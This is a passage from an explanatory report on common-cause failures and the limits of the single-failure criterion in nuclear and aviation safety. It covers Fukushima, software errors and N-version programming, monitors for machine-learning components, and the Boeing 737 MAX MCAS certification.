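The water disabled eleven of the twelve diesels by submerging some and destroying the seawater pumps or electrical switchgear that others needed. If each diesel had had an independent 1 percent chance of failing, the chance of losing at least eleven would have been about one in 10²¹. But the failures shared a cause, so the actual risk depended on how often a tsunami could flood the site.

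Units 1 and 2 also lost their batteries, which powered instruments and valves. Unit 3 kept some battery power for more than a day before its cooling failed too. The cores of all three reactors melted. The surviving diesel, at Unit 6, stood on higher ground and was air-cooled, so it did not need seawater. It later supplied Units 5 and 6.

The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company, had designed the plant for a much smaller tsunami and had since raised its estimate to about 6 meters. In 2008, the company calculated that a large earthquake farther along the coast could produce a 15.7-meter wave at the site, but it did not build defenses against such a wave before the accident. Japanese guidance also did not require designers to consider a prolonged loss of all alternating-current power, on the assumption that workers would restore the grid or a generator.

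Japan replaced its regulator in 2012 and issued new standards in July 2013. Plants must now plan for a tsunami higher than any on record, protect vital equipment from it and keep backup power that would survive an accident at the site. The standards apply to existing plants as well as new ones. Before the accident, measures for coping with a melting core had largely been voluntary.

In the United States, Criterion 2 already required designers to start from the most severe natural events on record and add a margin because those records are short and inaccurate. In March 2012, the NRC ordered plants to prepare for the loss of all alternating-current power and normal access to cooling water. Owners bought portable pumps and generators and arranged for more from depots in Memphis and Phoenix. A 2019 rule made the requirement permanent. However, the commission dropped a draft provision to require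 every plant to protect this equipment against newly estimated floods and earthquakes, and left those hazards to plant-by-plant review. If the original design underestimated flooding, one flood could still reach both the installed equipment and its portable replacement.

### Separation and its limits

Physical separation keeps a local event from reaching every train. Designers can put redundant equipment in different rooms, build fire barriers or run cables along different routes. Separation would have helped at Browns Ferry, where the fire spread along the cables. It is less useful when the cause affects the whole site, as the tsunami did at Fukushima, or when redundant lines have to run to the same place, as the hydraulic lines did in the DC-10's tail.

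A barrier can also have openings for cables, pipes and air ducts, and a fire can spread smoke and heat through them. The Browns Ferry fire started in the seal of a cable opening. Water from firefighting may then damage equipment that the flames never reached. An engineer who checks only the distance between two pumps would miss these routes. The NRC's *Issue 172* lists the movement of heat, smoke and water among concerns that the agency addressed through examinations of individual plants.

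Separate trains may still depend on the same people. The NRC describes an analysis of battery failures at one plant, which found that maintenance was the common link. Assigning different crews or servicing the trains on different days makes it less likely that one person will repeat a mistake, but neither measure helps if the trains are serviced using the same incorrect procedure.

Testing can reveal a fault in one train before it spreads, if the test resembles real use. The NRC notes that a motor-operated valve may open during a test but stick in an accident, when the difference in water pressure across it is much greater. If both trains use the same type of valve and engineers give both the same easy test, they may conclude that both valves work when neither would open in an accident.

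### Diversity and its limits

Diversity means performing the same function with equipment that works in different ways or comes from different designs. It protects against defects that separation cannot stop, such as a faulty part installed in every pump. The Code of Federal Regulations requires two independent systems, based on different design principles, for controlling the chain reaction. One must use control rods, which absorb neutrons, and the other typically adds boron to the water. Criterion 22 also calls for diversity in the protection system "to the extent practical".

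Different machines may still depend on the same equipment. At Fukushima, the flood did not directly disable two air-cooled diesel generators in a separate building, but they could not supply power because the water had reached their switchgear in the basement. At Three Mile Island, two auxiliary feedwater pumps ran on electricity and one on steam, but the closed valves blocked the water from all three. An engineer therefore has to trace each function from its power supply to the point where it acts on the reactor, including the controls and valves along the way.

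Diversity also means that mechanics need more kinds of spare parts and operators have more procedures to learn, and a second design may be less reliable than another copy of the first. In the beta-factor example, suppose that using a different pump cuts the shared probability from 0.001 to 0.0002 but raises that pump's separate failure probability from 0.009 to 0.03. The chance of losing both is then about 0.0002 + 0.009 × 0.03, or 4.7 × 10⁻⁴. This is less than half the original 1.1 × 10⁻³, even though one pump is worse. If the different pump's separate failure probability were above about 10 percent, the change would make the system less reliable.

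### How aircraft engineers look for shared causes

Each of the three checks on independence in the thrust-reverser example can miss a shared cause. In a zonal analysis, which examines the airplane area by area, the FAA expects engineers to consider maintenance mistakes and how installers might route or support wires, because the finished airplane may differ from the drawing. A failure that one system can tolerate becomes more serious if it damages a neighboring system.

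On the DC-10, a zonal analysis of the tail would have shown three hydraulic systems close to an engine. But this method can miss a connection between distant equipment, such as two computers at opposite ends of the airplane that rely on the same sensor. Engineers also have to repeat the affected part of the analysis when the airplane is modified, because the change may put a new pipe beside an old cable.

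A particular-risk analysis follows the effects of an outside event through the airplane. A burst tire might cut a hydraulic line and break a nearby wire, and fluid from the line might then reach hot equipment. The analysis can catch combinations that engineers could miss if they studied each system separately. Its results depend on which events the engineers list and how severe they assume each one will be. If they assume too narrow a path for debris, they may approve too little separation between systems. The FAA's definition of an external event excludes sabotage and other intentional acts, so an analysis limited to that definition would not cover a deliberate attack on several systems.

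Engineers use common-mode analysis to look for a shared origin, such as two valves from one production batch or two computers that run identical software. It can reveal links unrelated to the equipment's location. It is weakest when the engineers share the mistaken assumption they are looking for. For instance, two suppliers may build different pumps to the same specification, and if the specified flow is too low, both pumps will be too small.

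## Design and software errors, which the rule does not count as failures

The FAA classes a mistaken specification, like the one behind the two undersized pumps, as an error rather than a failure. This distinction limits what a single-failure analysis can find.

An engineer can go through a parts list and assume each item breaks, but nobody has a list of the mistakes in a design. The FAA includes errors among the possible causes of a failure condition, so applicants cannot ignore them. But the ban in section 25.1309(b)(1) covers only single failures, and the FAA relies on other methods to control errors.

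### The same mistake in every copy

Software does not wear out. A faulty program runs correctly until it receives an input that triggers the fault, so two computers running the same program on the same input will go wrong together, whereas two valves of the same design seldom wear out at the same moment. In the beta-factor model, β for such software faults is close to 1, so the second computer adds almost no protection against them.

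The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up for this reason about 40 seconds into its flight on June 4, 1996. It had two identical guidance units, one active and one on standby, running software written for the slower Ariane 4. A value related to the rocket's horizontal speed grew too large for the space the program allowed for it, and the standby unit shut down. The active unit did the same less than a tenth of a second later. The inquiry found that the designers had prepared mainly for random hardware failures, which a second unit would have covered.

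Under the FAA's definition, the two shutdowns would count as a single failure because they shared a cause. But to apply that definition before the flight, an analyst would have had to suspect the software.

According to the NRC's method for analyzing computer-based protection systems, engineers could usually assume that a shared fault in older analog equipment would develop slowly, through corrosion or early wear, so tests might catch it in one train before the others failed. Engineers cannot assume that a shared software fault will develop slowly.

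### Development assurance

Aircraft manufacturers control errors through development assurance, planned activities meant to give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. In 1998 an FAA advisory group warned that methods suited to simple systems might not adequately cover highly integrated, software-based ones. Two industry documents now describe most of this work, ARP4754 for the airplane and its systems and DO-178 for software.

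A program's level depends on the worst failure condition it could contribute to. The current edition, DO-178C, sets more objectives and requires more thorough testing for higher levels.

| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Each condition's separate effect on a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
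| C | Major | 62 | Every statement in the program |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set share of the program |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | Nothing |

Suppose a program should open a thrust reverser only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled the lever, but the programmer types "or" instead of "and". One test with both conditions true can satisfy level C, and the program passes it. Level B also requires a test in which the reverser stays shut, but the program passes that too if both conditions are false. Level A requires tests in which only one condition is true, and these reveal the mistake.

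Testing of this kind gives good evidence that a program meets its requirements, but weaker evidence that the requirements are right. If the engineers forgot that an airplane can bounce after touching down, the corrected program could pass every test and still open the reverser as the airplane left the ground again. ARP4754 recommends that developers check that requirements are correct and complete, but the check would catch this omission only if someone thought of the bounce.

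On October 7, 2008, one of three air-data units on a Qantas Airbus A330 began sending false spikes in its measurements of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The flight control computers normally filtered out such spikes, but their algorithm could not handle two that came about 1.2 seconds apart. The computers pitched the nose down twice, injuring at least 119 of the 315 people on board. The other two units were working, but a mistake in the logic that managed the redundancy let a single hardware failure affect the plane's controls.

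A common objection to development assurance is that a disciplined process is not evidence of a failure rate. For this reason, DO-178C does not allow applicants to derive a failure rate from a software level. A fault tree may therefore contain measured failure rates for valves but no rate for mistakes in the program that controls them. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, concludes that statistical methods cannot supply that rate. Showing a rate of one failure per billion hours would take three billion failure-free hours. A thousand computers running continuously would need more than 340 years to accumulate them, and any correction to the program would restart the count.

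Assurance can also replace redundancy. For a function whose failure would be catastrophic, the 2010 edition of ARP4754 accepts either two independently developed items at level B or a single item at level A. A manufacturer that relies on one item may have to show that its checks were independent enough to catch a catastrophic mistake. One undetected error can therefore bring down an airplane that complies with the guidance, even though the regulation forbids a design in which one failure could do so.

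### Programs written independently

Another defense, called N-version programming, is to have separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification and to use the output that most versions produce. With three versions, the result is still correct if one is faulty and the other two are correct. The method helps less the more often different versions fail on the same input.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile. After each program had passed an acceptance test of 200 inputs, the experimenters ran all 27 on one million inputs that simulated realistic use.

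Six of the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment never failed. The average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs, and the worst on about 9,000. If the failures had been independent, a majority in a typical group of three would have failed on only one or two inputs, but the actual average was about 40. Voting still helped, because a group of three failed about one-eighteenth as often as a single program. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

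Programmers who made different mistakes could still produce programs that failed on the same inputs. Many of the faults that caused simultaneous failures looked unrelated, and some lay in entirely different parts of the programs, but they were connected by the computation that those inputs required. Separating the programmers did not prevent this, since every correlated failure involved programs from both universities. Experience did not reliably prevent it either. One participant with more than ten years of professional programming wrote a program whose faults correlated with those of a student who had no professional experience.

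Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of the method, and three of his former students disputed the result. Knight and Leveson quote them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* as blaming casual classroom programming, the small size of the programming problem and inadequate testing. The critics pointed to a UCLA experiment that used paid two-person teams and a 64-page specification, up from six pages in the earlier study. Of the 82 faults that the UCLA teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

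Knight and Leveson replied that programs can fail together without containing identical faults, and that the published UCLA papers did not test for independent failures. They also argued that the longer specification dictated many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. Their comparison of the experiments includes a later one led by NASA.

| | Knight and Leveson | NASA | UCLA |
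|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 20 | 6 |
| Simulated inputs | 1,000,000 | 921,000 | 1,000 |
| Average failure rate, one program | 0.0007 | 0.006 | Not reported |
| Average failure rate, three programs voting | 0.00004 | 0.0002 | Not reported |
| Were failures independent? | No | No | Not tested |

The NASA result is the best answer to the critics. Its programmers worked at four universities with a method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics, John Kelly, belonged to the group that reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson. But all these experiments used students and small programs. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for their problem. They opposed relying on the method to reach one failure in a billion hours, but did not reject it altogether. Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment could confirm independence at such low failure rates.

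According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), interest in the method has revived because language models have made extra versions of a program much cheaper to write. Versions from one model could contain the same mistakes, so developers would still need to test whether they fail on the same inputs.

### Digital protection systems in reactors

As plants replaced the analog circuits in reactor protection systems with computers, the NRC staff worried that one software fault could disable every train. In 1991 they said digital systems would need some diversity, such as a reliable analog backup.

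The commissioners settled the policy in July 1993 in their decision on a staff paper, SECY-93-087. According to NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087*, they approved the staff's position only in part. An applicant had to analyze each postulated shared fault together with each event in the plant's accident analysis. If the fault could disable a safety function, the plant needed a diverse means of performing either that function or a different one, with documented reasons why the same fault was unlikely to affect that means. The control room also needed separate displays and manual controls for critical safety functions.

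The commissioners made the requirement easier to meet by allowing backup equipment that was not safety-grade. They also classed these faults as beyond the design basis, meaning too unlikely for the plant's standard accident analysis, so applicants could use realistic assumptions instead of the cautious ones required for a single failure. The NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024) keeps the distinction on the grounds that single failures are likely during a plant's life, while traditional analysis cannot predict how likely a shared design defect is.

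In the pipe-break example, the engineer would now assume that a software fault stops both trains from starting. If the core could go 30 minutes without the pumps and an operator could start them by hand in 10, the manual controls might be enough. If the core needed water within one minute, the plant would need a separate automatic system. The fault could also start equipment when nothing was wrong, and the NRC's guidance treats that case as the beginning of an accident.

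*Technical Basis for Evaluating Software-Related Common-Cause Failures* (Muhlheim and Wood, 2016), a report for the NRC, argues for diverse backups. It found that about 40 percent of operating plants had reported actual or potential common-cause failures in digital systems. That figure is not a failure rate, and the systems had generally operated safely. But engineers can design against only the weaknesses they know about, and the report concluded that diversity remained the primary protection against the rest. It also acknowledged drawbacks, including more complex designs and a greater risk of starting equipment unnecessarily.

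*Diversity*, an early-1990s letter to NRC chairman Ivan Selin, called the shared failures "conjectured" and noted that the staff had accepted very different remedies, sometimes including identical systems from different manufacturers.

Campbell (2022) made the industry's fuller case in *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations*, written for the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), which represents plant owners and suppliers. Campbell argued that digital standards had matured since 1993 and that the cost of diverse systems was delaying the replacement of obsolete equipment. At one utility, digital upgrades had reduced reactor shutdowns linked to turbine and feedwater controls by 74 to 95 percent. But those controls run all the time, so their record provides little evidence about rare faults in a protection system that stays on standby until an accident.

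Campbell's argument about requirements is stronger. Research on nuclear plant events had found that mistakes in system requirements were the leading contributor, and a backup built to the same requirements will repeat those mistakes. He proposed hazard analysis, in which engineers look for commands that would be unsafe in particular circumstances. In trials, teams found known defects in digital designs without being told about them. These results support using the method, but they do not show how many unknown defects a team would miss. Campbell described diversity and hazard analysis as complementary.

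In August 2022 the NRC's staff proposed a compromise in *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (SECY-22-0076; Dorman, 2022). It would let applicants omit a diverse backup if they could show that other measures were adequate or that the fault was not significant to risk. For the most important systems, the staff would not accept a claim that good design made the fault less probable, because experience was too limited to support such numbers. An applicant could instead assume a pessimistic probability and calculate the added risk. If an accident that requires the system occurs once in 10,000 years and the software fault is assumed to disable the system once in 100 demands, the fault adds one case of core damage per million years.

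The commissioners approved an edited version of the staff's proposal in May 2023. Under NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*, an applicant must still provide a diverse means if a shared fault is significant to risk and the applicant has not shown that other measures are adequate. The commissioners allowed more flexibility in the control room than the staff had proposed. Applicants may now propose an alternative to separate displays and controls if the plant has a comparable level of safety.

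Two months later, the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidance for Addressing Common Cause Failure* (2023) described how owners could use the new policy. An applicant would build a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use. Engineers would first identify unsafe commands that could occur in several trains and contribute to core damage or a large release of radiation. They would then look for the causes of each command and choose protections in proportion to the risk. If they overlooked an unsafe command, this process would add no protection against it, but a diverse backup might still work.

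### Machine-learning components

A neural network that finds a runway in a camera image learns from examples, so reviewers cannot trace each of its decisions to a written requirement. In *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023) found no broadly accepted way to determine failure rates for such components and no agreed way to demonstrate their assurance.

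Regulators have started to adapt development assurance to machine learning. In its 2024 concept paper on the subject, EASA asks developers to define the conditions in which a component will operate, show that the training and test data represent those conditions, and check its performance on unfamiliar data. The paper covers components that stop learning before approval. EASA did not expect to accept machine learning at the two highest assurance levels for the time being. In November 2025, it published a first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI for comment.

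The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance likewise separates systems that stop learning before use from those that keep learning in service, and favors starting with lower-risk uses. The NRC's AI strategic plan for 2023 to 2027 grades uses of AI by autonomy, from systems that advise staff to systems that operate without them, and anticipates closer scrutiny as autonomy increases. These documents are guidance and plans, and none sets a failure rate for a learned component.

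Designers can rely less on the network by adding a simpler monitor. Fenn and colleagues describe a monitor that checks a complex component's output and disconnects the component if the output is invalid. The monitor meets level A, while the complex component may need to meet only level C. In a landing system, for example, the monitor could compare the network's estimate of the airplane's position with satellite navigation and a radio altimeter, and hand control to the pilot if they disagreed.

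The monitor needs its own sensors. If it used the network's camera, dirt on the lens could mislead both, and one failure would defeat the design. It also has to catch nearly every dangerous output. The rate of undetected errors is

rate of dangerous outputs × fraction that the monitor misses.

If the network produces a dangerous output once in 1,000 flight hours, the monitor can miss at most one in a million of those outputs to meet the limit of one in a billion per flight hour. Level A gives confidence that the monitor performs its specified check, but that check may not catch the mistakes the network makes. Fenn and colleagues warn that a simple range check may be insufficient, because a wrong output can still look plausible. More checks can help, but they also make the monitor more complex and harder to verify.

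Disconnecting the network is safe only if the airplane can operate without it. If it cannot, Fenn and colleagues suggest a conventional backup at level A, with the learned component at level C. In the basic version of that design, the learned component has to detect its own failure and hand over control. Fenn and colleagues found little evidence that such components can do this reliably, so the design may also need a separate monitor to trigger the switch to the backup.

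## The Boeing 737 MAX and the judgment of what counts as catastrophic

Airliners must be designed so that no single failure can cause a condition graded as catastrophic. The rule doesn't cover conditions with lower grades, so the grade determines whether a design may depend on a single sensor.

The severity grade often depends on a prediction about how the pilots will respond. Under the FAA's definitions, a condition can move from major to hazardous if it creates so much work that the crew cannot be relied on to do their tasks accurately or completely. A fault that would destroy the airplane if the pilots did nothing can therefore be graded as major if they are expected to correct it easily.

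On the Boeing 737 MAX, a prediction of this kind was wrong, and two of the airplanes crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

### How one sensor came to control the stabilizer

The MAX is the fourth generation of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was already high. To meet the FAA's handling requirements in tight, high-speed turns, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabilizer to push the nose down.

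Boeing later extended MCAS to low speeds because flight tests had shown unacceptable handling as the airplane approached a stall, the point where the wing loses lift. The stabilizer has less effect at low speeds, so Boeing increased how far MCAS could move it in one activation from about 0.6 degrees to 2.5.

The airplane had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor read too high while the flaps were retracted and the autopilot was off, MCAS moved the stabilizer. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that MCAS did not compare the sensors and lacked limits on its power that matched its hazard classification.

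According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", even if the stabilizer moved as far as MCAS could take it. That was two severity levels below "catastrophic", so the single-failure ban did not apply.

Boeing had tested the hazard in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the control column grow heavier. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor itself, which would also have set off a false stall warning and made the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagree.

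Boeing also assumed that pilots would need one second to recognize the problem and three to react. At the MCAS rate, the stabilizer would move

0.27° per second × 4 seconds ≈ 1.1°.

Boeing expected pilots to overcome that easily. A full low-speed activation lasted about nine seconds, so the assumption covered less than half of it.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support those times. The three-second figure appeared in 1968 guidance for autopilots, when crews watched the equipment constantly. It was meant for test pilots who knew which failure was coming. A NASA study of airline pilots had found much longer delays, even for events the pilots expected.

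Boeing concluded that repeated activations would be no worse than one, because the pilots would restore the trim each time. But using the trim switches also reset MCAS, which moved the stabilizer again if the sensor still read high five seconds later. If a pilot reversed only 1.5 of each activation's 2.5 degrees, the stabilizer would be 4 degrees out of position after four activations, and the pilot would have to pull much harder to hold the nose up.

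In its failure analysis, Boeing had studied one "worst-case" combination, in which one angle-of-attack sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. It had already graded that combination as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis after adding MCAS. The panel concluded that this approach missed the dangerous effects of a false reading from one sensor, which a single-failure analysis is supposed to examine.

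The sources differ on how far Boeing reconsidered the low-speed extension. Boeing told the NTSB that pilots had reassessed the hazards in a simulator after the change in March 2016 and that their grade had stayed the same. The panel found no documented safety analysis of any MCAS version after the high-speed one. Both accounts can be true if the simulator work was never included in the formal assessment.

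Boeing graded one MCAS failure condition as hazardous, which normally requires a probability of no more than one in ten million per flight hour. It met that figure partly by factoring in a one-in-1,000 chance that the airplane would be in the relevant part of its flight envelope, so the failure itself only had to be as rare as about one in 10,000. The panel thought engineers should use the one-in-1,000 figure to choose flight tests, not to meet a safety target.

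Some people at Boeing had seen warning signs. The US House transportation committee's majority staff reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a 2012 simulator session and called the result catastrophic. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single angle-of-attack sensor.

### Lion Air 610 and Ethiopian Airlines 302

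When Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on October 29, 2018, its left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than its right. Mechanics had recently installed the left sensor as a replacement, and *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) reports that investigators found it had not been calibrated properly.

The captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started during takeoff. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS acted again. They extended the flaps for almost two minutes, then retracted them. Over the next six minutes MCAS activated more than 20 times. The pilots countered each activation, but only partly at the end, and the airplane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

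A different crew had survived the same fault on the airplane's previous flight. After several activations, the captain noticed the stabilizer moving and used two cutout switches to disconnect its electric motor. When he switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he disconnected it again. The crew finished the flight using the manual trim wheel. The procedure Boeing relied on could work, but the crew took much longer to use it than Boeing had assumed.

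On November 7, the FAA ordered new instructions telling MAX crews to use that procedure. This interim remedy still depended on pilots identifying the fault in time. In an internal analysis the next month, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix to MCAS.

On March 10, 2019, the left sensor's reading on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after takeoff, 59 degrees above the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain only partly reversed the movement. He fully countered a second activation, but the airplane was still out of trim. Flight recorder data suggest that the crew then used the cutout switches.

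Disconnecting the electric trim motor stopped MCAS, but the pilots still had to pull on the column to stay level. The manual trim wheel gets harder to turn as speed and mistrim increase. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that the crew had reconnected the motor. MCAS activated once more, and the airplane dived. All 157 people on board died.

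| What Boeing assumed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots would readily recognize unwanted trim | The earlier Lion Air crew noticed it after several activations |
| Pilots would immediately trim away the extra force | The Ethiopian captain reversed only part of the first activation |
| Pilots would follow the runaway-stabilizer procedure | Flight 610's crew kept using the trim switches; Flight 302's crew apparently used the cutout switches while out of trim |
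| Repeated activations would be no worse than one | Flight 610 crashed after more than 20 |

### Where the investigations agree and differ

Investigators agree that false readings from one sensor activated MCAS on both flights and that the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed. The final *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigator, covers the certification of MCAS, maintenance and the crew's actions. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the KNKT report's conclusion that the assumed responses were "incorrect and inconsistent with the FHA [functional hazard assessment] classification of Major".

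Investigators differ more on the role of the pilots and airlines. The Indonesian investigators included poor pilot training among the major contributors, according to DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019). Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, focused on MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but objected that the report had neglected the crew's performance and how the airline had prepared its pilots.

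The NTSB and the Ethiopian investigators also disagree about why the sensor failed. The Ethiopian investigators attributed it to an electrical fault dating from manufacture, while the NTSB concluded that an object, probably a bird, had struck the sensor. The cause matters less for the hazard grade than for preventing sensor failures, because a single-failure analysis has to cover a false reading whatever its origin.

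The Joint Authorities Technical Review panel found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rules in deciding that the MAX could be certified as a changed version of an older airplane, but that those rules let them examine changes piecemeal. The House staff put more weight on commercial pressure, concealment by Boeing and conflicts of interest among Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on those employees, but its task was to review the certification, not to investigate misconduct.

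### What the FAA delegated and what it saw

A manufacturer needs a type certificate, the FAA's approval of a design, before it can sell an airliner. Boeing applied for an amended certificate for the MAX in 2012 and received it in March 2017. The FAA had authorized a group of Boeing employees to approve documents and make many of the compliance findings on the agency's behalf. Most aviation regulators delegate work in this way in some form. About 1,500 people worked in the group, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45 staff, including 24 engineers.

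The FAA at first delegated acceptance of about 40 percent of the MAX certification plans, and later delegated more. It initially kept the safety documents related to MCAS for its own review, then delegated those too.

Some FAA staff knew about MCAS, but Boeing had spread the description across several documents, and different groups at the FAA received different parts. The documents did not make clear which sensors MCAS used or how far it could move the stabilizer, and Boeing did not update the certification plans to describe the extension of MCAS to low speeds. The summary of the hazard assessment that the FAA received left out the important assumptions and arrived too late to influence the design.

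The FAA pilots who set training requirements also lacked information about MCAS. Boeing removed the description of MCAS from the draft crew manual in early 2016. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about the extension of MCAS to low speeds.

The rules for modified airplanes made the problem harder to see because they focused reviews on what had changed and what the change affected. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect them. But MCAS used their readings, so the panel recommended that reviews also cover "areas affecting a change".

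The panel believed that the design would probably have been safer if the FAA had been more involved. It thought that fully informed staff would have asked for a separate analysis of how MCAS used the stabilizer. That analysis might have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the hinged surface that pilots move with the control column. But the FAA's small staff might still have missed the danger.

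### The redesign and the 2020 law

The FAA grounded the MAX on March 13, 2019. The FAA (2022) summary of its review lists three problems with MCAS that the redesign had to address: it relied on one sensor, it repeated its commands after a reset, and it could move the stabilizer too far. Boeing's new software compares readings from the two sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It normally allows one activation each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it lets the pilots control the airplane with the column alone.

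In June 2019, FAA pilots testing the redesign simulated a computer fault that moved the stabilizer, and recovery took longer than the agency would accept. The fault was reclassified as catastrophic, so Boeing changed the software to make the two flight control computers check each other. The FAA let the plane return to service in November 2020 and required simulator training for MAX pilots.

In September 2019 the NTSB issued seven recommendations. It noted that the FAA's guidance allowed assumptions about pilots without clear direction on how to account for several alerts at once. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), it recommended better ways to validate such assumptions and similar reassessments of most other passenger airplanes.

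Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including how systems that act without a pilot's command can fail. The FAA must review and validate assumptions about human behavior before it delegates compliance findings on critical design features. The law also protects employees who do delegated work from interference by their managers.

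The act had a narrower effect on the 2024 guidance. The FAA says the guidance carries out section 115 of the act by emphasizing that applicants should clearly document certain technical details, failure modes, and pilots' response times to those failures. A reviewer can then question a four-second assumption that might once have stayed in Boeing's internal files. But the guidance is voluntary, and a documented assumption can still be wrong.

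The 2024 rule that wrote the single-failure ban into section 25.1309 did not originate with the MAX. The FAA lists four NTSB recommendations that the rule addresses, and none came from the 2019 report on the MAX. One, issued in 2014 after a battery fire on a Boeing 787, asked the FAA to ensure that applicants justify the assumptions in safety assessments of new technology. The NTSB had therefore raised a similar weakness more than two years before the FAA certified the MAX.

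Congress also relaxed part of its reform in December 2022. The act had barred the FAA from certifying airliners without modern crew-alerting systems after that month, but Congress exempted two unfinished versions of the MAX on the condition that Boeing add other safety improvements to the fleet.

### Misapplied rule or faulty trigger?

One reading is that the rule was sound and Boeing misapplied it. Under Boeing's own instructions, engineers were to remove a hazard or design protection against it before relying on pilots, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that they had not done this for MCAS. If Boeing had simulated the false sensor reading with all its alarms, the test pilots might have rated the failure as more severe. A catastrophic rating would have ruled out reliance on one sensor, just as such a rating ruled out reliance on one computer during the redesign.

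Another FAA standard might have exposed the problem. The panel thought MCAS and related functions might count as a stall identification system, which makes a stall obvious to the pilots. Under FAA guidance, such a system was unacceptable if a single failure could cause it to activate by mistake. Applying that guidance would not have required anyone to grade the failure as catastrophic first.

On the opposing reading, a ban that depends on the applicant's judgment of severity invites this result. A lower severity grade requires less equipment and analysis, and it may attract less attention from the regulator. The applicant also designs the tests that support the grade. Boeing could reach a grade of "major" using assumptions that, according to the NTSB, were consistent with FAA regulations and guidance and that the company used on all its models. Better compliance with that guidance would not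 necessarily have exposed the mistake.

The pilots were in effect the backup for the sensor, but they were not independent of it, because the false reading that activated MCAS also set off the alarms that made the fault harder to diagnose. If the backup had been a piece of equipment, engineers would have counted both effects as a single failure. But a pilot's late response is an error rather than a failure, so the ban did not apply to it in the same way.

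The evidence favors the second reading, although Boeing's omissions made the outcome worse. The ban on catastrophic single failures worked once a failure had the right severity grade, but that grade depended on assumed pilot response times that no known study supported.

Removing the severity test would be impractical, because an airliner would then need a backup for every part whose loss only adds to the crew's work. The panel recommended a more limited remedy, in which the FAA would review every major hazard that is controlled mainly by crew action to see whether it could be catastrophic. That review would have covered MCAS. It would also cover many ordinary failures, but manufacturers could support the major grade for those failures with tests on typical airline pilots who don't know what is about to fail.

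## Whether counting failures measures risk

The single-failure criterion can favor the more dangerous of two designs, because it is based on how many failures an accident requires and not on how often those failures happen. This is true even if engineers draw the system boundary correctly, find every shared cause and judge every outcome accurately.

### One rare failure against two common ones

Design A contains one part whose failure would cause an accident. The part is very reliable and fails about once in ten million years. Design B has an accident only if two independent parts both fail, but each has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in a given year. If a failed part stays broken until the end of the year, the risks are

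- Design A: 10⁻⁷ per year;
- Design B: 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ per year.

Design A breaks the rule and Design B satisfies it, although B is ten times as likely to have the accident. Replacing A with B would make the plant compliant but less safe. The gap widens if the two parts in B are not fully independent. If 4 percent of their failures shared a cause, B's risk would be about 4 × 10⁻⁵ per year, 400 times A's.

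The criterion also ignores how often a plant needs the system. In the next example, one cooling train fails on one demand in 100. With a second train, both fail on one demand in 1,000, rather than the one in 10,000 expected if they failed independently, because the trains share some causes of failure.

| | Accident expected once in 10 years | Accident expected once in 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|
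| Core damage per year with one train | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Core damage per year with two trains | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ |
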